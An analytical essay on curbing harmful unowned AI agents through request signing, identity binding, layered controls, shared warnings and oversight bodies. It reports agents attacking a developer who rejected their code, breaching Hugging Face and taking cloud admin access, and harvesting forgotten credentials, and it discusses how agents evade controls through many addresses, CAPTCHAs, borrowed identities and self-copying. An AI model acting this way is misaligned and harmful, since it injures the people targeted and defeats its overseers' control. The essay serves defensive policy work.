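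Some companies have started using signed requests before the standards are finished. *web-bot-auth*, a guide on a personal website, lists OpenAI's Operator agent as signing its requests and Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services and Vercel as checking signatures. This one guide is thin evidence, and it doesn't show what share of agents sign. The 2025 AI Agent Index found few agents with identifiers that a website could check, which suggests that the share was small.

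### What happens if a website refuses unidentified agents?

The insurer has good reasons to identify its agent, because it wants shops to accept the agent's orders and doesn't want a fraudster's agent to pass as its own. An unowned agent that sells maps honestly might also benefit from a stable identity, since satisfied customers could find it again. A harmful one has little to gain from an identity that websites can use to block it. Identity systems therefore reach harmful unowned agents only where services restrict visitors who don't identify themselves.

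In a hypothetical example, a website has 10,000 pages of trail photographs, and an unowned agent tries to copy them all for its maps. If the site accepts all visitors, the agent could finish in an afternoon.

The site might instead limit each internet address to 20 pages an hour unless the visitor signs its requests. The agent would then need 500 hours, or about three weeks. But if it spread its requests across 100 addresses, it would need only five hours. The same limit would give a class of 30 pupils sharing their school's address less than one page each per hour.

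Under Web Bot Auth, a stricter site could refuse all unsigned requests by returning an error and asking for a signature. But ordinary browsers don't sign their requests, so the site would need another way to admit people, such as a login or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell humans from software. Chan and colleagues report that CAPTCHAs tend to be unreliable, so the agent might get in by passing for a person. It could also buy a domain and sign its requests.

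To keep out unowned agents that sign their requests, a site would have to accept only agents whose keys a trusted issuer has linked to a verified company or person.

| The site's rule | The insurer's agent | A harmful unowned agent | Who is wrongly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | Gets in | Gets in | Nobody |
| Limit unsigned visitors | Signs and avoids the limit | Slows down, signs or uses many addresses | People who share an address |
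| Refuse unsigned visitors | Signs and gets in | Signs or passes for a person | Small developers whose software doesn't sign, and people who fail the CAPTCHA |
| Refuse agents with no verified company or person | Gets in | Needs a false or borrowed identity, or passes for a person | Hobbyists, and people without documents the issuer accepts |

Only the last rule does much to stop a determined unowned agent, but it also excludes more people who have done nothing wrong than any other rule does. Meunier and Major caution that a missing signature is not evidence of bad intent, because most web requests are unsigned.

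The agent could also look for another photograph library. A strict rule matters more at a service that is hard to replace, such as a large marketplace or GitHub. But such services would lose some legitimate business by adopting one, and much of the benefit would go to people elsewhere whom the agent might have harmed.

In Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Galilee, Papper and Galloni make the commercial case against blocking agents: "Block it and you block your customer." They assume that a person or business is paying for whatever an agent does. That is true of a shopper's agent, but not of one that funds itself or runs on hacked servers.

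### False and borrowed identities

Even where a service requires a verified identity, one person may control many accounts. Security researchers call this a *Sybil attack*. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it. The fraud would have been much harder if each account had to belong to a different verified person.

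It would still have been possible, because people can lend or sell their identities. Suppose a service allows five agents per person. To get 1,000 accounts, an unowned agent would need 200 people to cooperate, which is expensive and gives investigators 200 people to question. But a large company may have a legitimate need for 1,000 agents, so the service would have to allow companies more. A person helping the agent could then register a shell company to get the higher limit.

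Borrowed credentials are probably the more common problem. NIST reports that people often give agents their own passwords or long-lasting access keys. The agent then appears to the service to be that person. A worker's personal agent would look the same as an unowned agent that had stolen the worker's password. NIST also warns that agents can find forgotten credentials on their own and use them to gain more access.

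NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to its user, with credentials that expire quickly and permit only what the task requires. Like short-lived access keys for models, this helps against both kinds of agent. But it depends on busy employees using it, and NIST notes that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

Suppose a blockchain registry gives the map-selling agent a permanent number and links it to a wallet and customer ratings. Customers can then check that they are dealing with the same agent as last month. But if anyone with a wallet can register an agent, the entry may not name a responsible person. The agent could also invent customers to improve its ratings, or register again to get rid of bad ones.

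A registry could make starting again more expensive by requiring a deposit that victims could claim against. Chan and colleagues include a similar arrangement, escrow, among their tools for making agents keep agreements. A deposit might compensate a victim even if the agent had no owner, but somebody would have to judge the claim, and the deposit might not cover the damage.

An agent can also use a genuine identity for a harmful act. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, describes a gap between identity and authority that several organisations are trying to close, including GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers. But even a precise record of an agent's authority won't stop a harmful act within that authority, such as Kiro's deletion at Amazon. At best, the record will later show which agent acted and who had given it permission.

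### The agent that attacked a software developer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him, apparently to shame him into accepting the code.

The operator came forward anonymously after six days, and nobody has publicly identified them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, lists the deployer as unknown. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software.

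*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) gives the operator's account. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see all of the agent's activity. The operator's messages to the agent were usually five to ten words long and often told it to respond to people without checking with the operator first. The operator said they didn't order the post or read it before it was published, but didn't explain why they left the agent running for six more days.

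Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20% likely that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% likely that a human was pretending to be an agent. He bases these estimates partly on a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity and on differences between the agent's writing and the operator's. They come from one person, who was the target of the post. He could see the agent's public activity on GitHub but not its private logs, and he acknowledges that the operator could have made up the whole account.

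The operator could have stopped the agent at any time, so it was far from self-sovereign. But it was unowned in the weaker sense that its operator was hidden and no identifiable person took responsibility for it. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the agent's GitHub account then became inactive. He had found clues to the operator's location and background but didn't publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

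Web Bot Auth could have shown that several requests came from the same software, but it would not have revealed the operator, who could have published the key without giving a name. The operator showed control of the agent by posting on its blog, but the post didn't identify them.

Identity binding could have helped more if GitHub, or an organisation it trusted, had verified the operator and kept the name private. Shambaugh could have sent a complaint through GitHub on the first day, and if he had sued, a court could have asked for the name. The operator might also have supervised the agent more closely. If nobody had been behind the agent, GitHub would have had no name to keep, but it could still have suspended the account.

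### Who would lose anonymity, and who would control access?

Chan and colleagues accept that identity requirements can harm people who have good reasons to be anonymous. Suppose a hospital worker uses an agent to send evidence of wrongdoing to several newspapers. If every site that accepts the agent requires a verified person behind it, somebody holds a record that could expose the worker. A leak could lead to harassment, and fear of a leak might deter the worker from sending anything.

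They therefore don't recommend identity binding for every use of agents. Where it is appropriate, a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only in defined circumstances, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Meunier and Major also point out that a signing key can represent a company or a role, which avoids exposing an individual.

Another objection is that these systems could give too much power to the companies that run them. Cloudflare helps write the Web Bot Auth protocol and sells website owners tools for admitting, blocking and charging agents. If a few such companies decided which signatures to trust by default, a small developer's agent could lose access to much of the web, even though few website owners had deliberately excluded it.

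Galilee and colleagues share this concern, and warn of a future in which "a handful of stacks own discovery, identity, and payments". They propose using open standards that any company can implement and letting website owners choose their own identity providers. They also describe Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site with a record of a customer's logins or past purchases can issue an anonymous token, which the customer's agent then presents to other sites. The token shows those sites that someone vouches for the visitor without revealing who the visitor is.

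Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this answer, but it is partly convincing. An open standard would let a competitor check the same signatures, and PACT could spare many people from showing a passport to use an agent. But neither guarantees a real choice, because most website owners may keep the default settings, and a new issuer is of little use if the large sites don't accept its tokens. Anonymous tokens also reduce accountability. If an agent with a token defrauds somebody, the victim can learn who was behind it only if the issuer can trace the token, and traceable tokens give the customer less privacy.

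If sites accept credentials from 50 issuers and one sells them without checking anybody, harmful agents will go to that issuer, much as copies of an agent accumulate on lax hosts. Sites can stop accepting its credentials, but its honest customers will then lose access too. Somebody also has to decide which issuers to remove, and if most sites leave that to Cloudflare or a similar company, that company becomes the gatekeeper after all.

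## How much would the controls cover together, and who could run them?

A harmful agent that gets past an identity check may still lose access to its model, server or money. Several controls together should therefore stop more agents than any one alone. The gain depends on how often they fail to stop the same agents.

### Why coverage does not simply multiply

Suppose 800 out of 1,000 harmful unowned agents rely on ordinary model providers, cloud hosts, payment firms and identity systems. The other 200 avoid all four by running small open-weight models on hacked machines. These numbers are invented, since nobody has counted such agents.

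Each service has one control, which stops half of the 800 agents. The controls work independently, so each also stops half of the agents that the others miss. The first leaves 400, the second 200, the third 100 and the fourth 50. Another 200 agents never met a control, so 250 of the 1,000 remain and combined coverage is 75%.

Together, the four controls miss 250 of the 1,000 agents, but an estimate based only on each control's total would be about 130. Each control stops 400 agents, or 40%. If every agent had the same 40% chance of being stopped at each control, the share left after all four would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 13%, and coverage would be 87% instead of the actual 75%.

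| Number of controls | Actual coverage | Coverage if every agent faced a 40% risk each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 64% |
| 4 | 75% | 87% |
| 8 | 79.7% | 98.3% |

Such controls can't stop more than 80% of the agents, however many are added. A fifth control would stop only 25 more agents, while finding a quarter of the 200 hidden ones, perhaps by cleaning hacked servers faster, would stop 50.

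The controls may not be independent, even among the 800. If all four operators used the same list of suspicious addresses, they would stop the same 400 agents and coverage would stay at 40%. If two controls caught opposite halves of the 800, those two alone would reach 80%.

The reachable group may also shrink as controls tighten. Qu and colleagues point out that account suspensions and policy changes give developers a reason to build agents that depend less on any one platform. If 100 of the 800 moved to hacked machines, the ceiling would fall to 70% and the four controls would stop about 66%.

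Some evidence suggests that the reachable group is large today. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which proposes tracing agents through their accounts with model providers, describes commercial inference as the default way to run a capable agent. Malicious operators use it too, because it is convenient and offers the best models. A suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. But these operators used commercial models when access was easy, so the cases are weak evidence of how many would keep using them if access became harder.

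Coverage can be much lower for enterprise agents. Suppose that of 1,000 harmful ones, 700 misuse valid permissions inside their own companies and 300 attack outsiders. Four outside controls of the same strength would stop about 281 of the 300, or 28% of the total. The other 700 might never trigger a control because, as Bollinger and colleagues note, their network traffic is authorised and their spending is legitimate. More controls at outside services would not help against these agents, which are mainly their owners' responsibility.

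### Is it enough to make unowned agents rare?

The 250 survivors in the first example are consistent with Qu and colleagues' claim that centralised control affects how common self-sovereign agents are, but not whether they exist. The researchers add that the law deters only people who fear it, which may not include someone who releases an agent as an experiment or for a cause.

Even if hosts removed copies fast enough to eliminate one population, someone could release another agent, though it would have to start from a single copy.

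For many harms, reducing the number of agents is good enough. If each agent sends 10,000 scam messages a day, removing 75% of the agents removes about 75% of the messages. Email filters are useful for the same reason, even though some spam always gets through.

Other harms need only one agent. Suppose each agent has a small chance, p, of causing a disaster in a given year, such as shutting down a region's hospitals. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one of n agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

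| Yearly chance for each agent | Chance of a disaster with 1,000 agents | With 250 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 2.5% |

Removing three quarters of the agents removes about three quarters of the risk of disaster if each agent is very unlikely to cause one. If each is fairly likely to cause one, a disaster remains probable even after the removal, so reducing the number of agents achieves less as they become more dangerous.

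The surviving agents may also differ from the average agent. Those on hacked machines probably use weaker models, which would make them less dangerous. Those that depended on ordinary services and still got past four controls may be unusually good at hiding.

Qu and colleagues argue that even rare agents could matter, and cite early malware, botnets and blockchains, which all looked marginal at first. These examples are somewhat selective, because plenty of other marginal software disappeared without consequence. The comparison is most convincing for an agent that can copy itself, since one surviving copy could rebuild the population. But if it rented servers to do so, it would face the hosts' controls again.

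### Passing a warning from one service to the next

When services act separately, an agent has time to replace each one it loses. Suppose the agent that sells hiking maps starts sending people fake invoices. Its model provider bans its account, but the agent opens an account with another provider the next morning. A week later, the host receives a complaint and shuts down the server. By then the agent has a copy of itself on another server, and it still has its money.

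With a shared warning system, the model provider would alert the host on the day of the ban. The alert would include the internet address the requests came from, the time, the type of harm and the provider's level of confidence. The host would find the server, check it for evidence such as a burst of outgoing email, and disconnect it. If the server's files contained a wallet address, the host could pass the address to the issuer of the stablecoins in that wallet. The agent could lose its model, server and money within hours, and would struggle to buy replacements.

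The chain can fail at several points. The address may belong to a relay, or the provider's customer may be a router that can't identify its users. If the agent was using the insurer's stolen key, the warning might identify the insurer as the culprit. No warning would reach the 200 agents that use none of these services.

During the July attack, Modal closed off the agents' rented workspace after a warning from Hugging Face, but connecting the attack to OpenAI took longer. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders had accessed several service credentials. Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that same day, without realising that its own agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials that it had found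 during a separate investigation. OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same only after Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked those credentials.

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but the connection to OpenAI came from comparing credentials. If Hugging Face had shared identifiers for those credentials on 16 July and OpenAI had searched its records, the match might have come four days earlier. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but possibly early enough to stop the agents that gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud on 19 July.

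### Reporting, suspension and appeal

In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange, mostly in anticipation of future risks. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a specified kind of event. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it.

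A system designed for one of these activities can harm another. If sharing an early warning triggers a legal duty to report, companies will share less. If the reporting rules are too broad, minor cases will bury the serious ones. A duty to report also doesn't ensure that anyone is ready to act. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, for example, sat in an inbox for almost 36 hours.

The Forum's members would have to comply with any reporting rules, so they have an interest in narrow ones. Bollinger and colleagues want governments to go further by making reporting mandatory, modelled on aviation and nuclear safety, and giving oversight bodies access to private data such as cloud logs. The two positions are partly compatible, because companies could report serious incidents to an authority and share near misses confidentially, which is close to what the Forum recommends.

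Reid and colleagues give another reason to share reports. A failure that starts when several companies' agents interact may cause visible damage at only one company, and the others won't learn of it unless that company tells them.

Hosts also need common rules for responding to a warning. These could let a host slow or pause an account for a few hours based on the warning alone, but require it to have its own evidence for a longer suspension. The customer would learn which company issued the warning and have one place to appeal, with a deadline for the answer. If the appeal succeeded, every service would have to lift its suspension. Without that rule, an insurer might regain access to its model but remain locked out of its bank account.

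The rules might also require a call with an identified person, since a language model can write a persuasive appeal. The insurer could easily meet this requirement, but an honest hobbyist could not do so and stay anonymous.

Publishing regular figures on appeals would help outsiders judge the system. Anthropic already publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals it processes (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In a pooled system, a high rate of successful appeals would be a sign that companies were acting on bad warnings.

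### Could the companies run it themselves?

Private companies have the strongest practical claim to run a shared system, because they hold the records and can cut off service. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan expects them to build most of the infrastructure that agents need. Companies can make money by providing control over agents and compatibility with other services, because customers want both.

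Chan expects companies to do less about systemic risks, because few customers choose an agent for its effect on everyone else. In one of his examples, several businesses use the same company's agent to manage their inventory. An attacker who hides instructions on a supplier's website could hijack all their agents at once. Each business would see only its own problem, so somebody would have to combine their reports to recognise the attack.

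The companies made a start in March 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are taking part. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Forum's 2026 brief credits the exchange with concrete safety improvements, but gives no figures for warnings sent or accounts closed.

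Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also major cloud hosts, so a model provider could in principle pass a warning to a host within this group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's commitment to share "threat patterns and indicators" through the Forum.

For unowned agents, however, the agreement has two large gaps. First, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limits the exchange to member firms, which leaves out payment companies, smaller hosts and the independent companies that serve open-weight models. Second, its definition of a threat covers attempts to access or manipulate frontier models without authorisation, so an agent that pays for its inference and uses it to defraud pensioners doesn't clearly qualify. The Forum says it wants to include more AI developers and is exploring how to share information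 with governments.

### What governments could add

Governments can compel companies to take part and can protect those that act in good faith. Reid and colleagues point out that most parts of an emergency system already exist. Stock exchanges halt trading, software registries withdraw bad releases, and response teams coordinate during cyberattacks. But no one has the authority to order a halt across many platforms, or clear legal protection for doing so. Unlike a voluntary agreement among companies, legislation could provide both.

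Chan notes that financial regulators acted only after disasters. The United States standardised its trading halts after the 1987 stock market crash and created a council to watch for system-wide risks after the 2008 crisis. He nevertheless recommends that, for now, governments only monitor how well private infrastructure works and bring companies together where that helps, intervening further if evidence shows that the infrastructure is failing. He also warns that governments may lack the technical skill to build such systems, and that people may avoid government-built ones for fear of surveillance or censorship.

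By Chan's test, the July attack strengthens the case for government involvement, at least in sharing warnings. Two companies in direct contact took four days to discover that they were investigating the same incident. One case does not show that private arrangements generally fail, but these companies were well resourced and had strong reasons to find out.

American plans are still at an early stage. The government's AI Action Plan calls for an AI information sharing and analysis centre led by the Department of Homeland Security. *AI Integrity* (2026) reports that the planned centre would serve critical infrastructure sectors that use AI but leave out the companies that develop frontier models. In June 2026 the paper still recommended that the department establish a centre, and that it include developers and data centre operators. The standards agency NIST held a workshop on the subject in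 May 2026, and the slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list the Frontier Model Forum's arrangement on the agenda.

The companies say they want faster action. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others signed an open letter in August calling on governments and technology companies to prepare for AI-driven cyberattacks. But the letter doesn't require anyone to pass on a warning.

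### An independent monitor

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body that would watch for AI systems operating outside human control. It would neither regulate companies nor respond to incidents. Governments, universities, charities and individual researchers would contribute evidence, mostly from public sources. One model for the body is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses public information to supplement its inspections.

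They estimate that the body would need about $50 million over its first two to three years, or roughly $17 million to $25 million a year. Most would come from philanthropic foundations. The body would limit any one funder's share and take no money from AI companies, even through intermediaries. These rules would let it publish findings that embarrass a company or a government. But they acknowledge that foundations are not democratically accountable and can change their priorities quickly.

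The body's greater weakness is that it could not demand cloud logs or billing records, which Bollinger and colleagues think providers are unlikely to volunteer. It might notice from public records that an escaped agent was spreading across servers, but it would have to ask the hosts to act. For agents misusing their permissions inside a company, the body would probably be more useful for assessing risks before deployment than for catching misuse as it happens, according to the paper.

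Outside investigators depend on a company's cooperation. After the July attack, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could examine the agents' transcripts because OpenAI let them work on its premises. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A new monitor would need similar rights by law or contract.

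| Who runs the system | What it could see | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Their own accounts, servers and payments | Suspend service quickly | Little commercial reason to protect outsiders |
| Governments | Whatever the law lets them demand | Compel reports, protect operators that act, hear appeals | Slow, national, and open to political misuse |
| Independent monitor | Public evidence and what others volunteer | Investigate and warn | Cannot demand records or suspend anyone |

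These roles could be combined. Companies would exchange warnings and carry out suspensions, because delay helps the agent. A law would guarantee an appeal and define when the companies are protected from liability, and an independent body would check a sample of their decisions. As of early December 2026, the Forum's exchange is the only arrangement described here in which companies regularly share warnings, and it doesn't include payment firms.

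### What pooling would cost

The most common harm would be suspending innocent customers. Suppose the services have a million business accounts that run agents, of which 1,000 are harmful, and that a shared detection system flags 90% of the harmful accounts and only 0.1% of the innocent ones. It would flag 900 harmful accounts and 999 innocent ones. If the services suspended every flagged account, more than half of the suspended businesses would have done nothing wrong. In a pooled system, each might lose its model, servers and payments at about the same time.

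Requiring two services to find evidence separately would greatly reduce wrongful suspensions. If both had the same error rates and their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 810 harmful accounts and only one innocent one. But if the second service trusts the first one's warning, its agreement adds nothing and the 999 innocent businesses stay suspended. A host that receives a warning should therefore look for its own evidence.

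Pooling also creates a privacy risk. A model provider has records of what a customer's agent wrote, a host has records of where it ran, and a bank has records of whom it paid. Together, those records could reveal a journalist's sources or a company's plans to buy a competitor. Companies could reduce the risk by sharing only addresses and credential identifiers, and by deleting them after a few weeks. Chan suggests combining anonymised data from different companies to look for large-scale failures. That might reveal a fault affecting many businesses, but a host couldn't use anonymised data to identify which agent to suspend. Bollinger and colleagues expect that even an independent monitor's records would attract hackers.

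Whoever controls the warnings would also gain power over competitors. Several of the companies best placed to run the system sell their own models, cloud services and agents. One of them could treat a rival's customers more harshly than its own, or be slow to correct a mistake. Identity systems have the same gatekeeper problem, but the stakes are higher here because a business could lose several services at once. Competition law restrains such behaviour, and the Frontier Model Forum built safeguards into its exchange to comply with that law. But Chan warns that worries about competition may lead companies to share less than safety requires. If a government controlled the system, officials could use it to silence a critic's agent.

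Finally, a single error could disable many legitimate agents at once. Suppose a warning identifies a harmful agent by software that thousands of hospitals and insurers also use. If every service acts on the warning automatically, appointments and claims could stop across a country within minutes. An attacker might cause this deliberately by making a harmful agent resemble a popular one.

Operators could limit the damage from a mistaken warning by capping how many accounts it can suspend before a person reviews it. They could also test new warnings on a small share of accounts first and exempt hospitals from automatic suspension. Each safeguard would give a harmful agent more time or somewhere to hide. An agent that copies itself every hour could make many copies during a day-long review, but a hospital wrongly cut off for that day might have to cancel surgeries.
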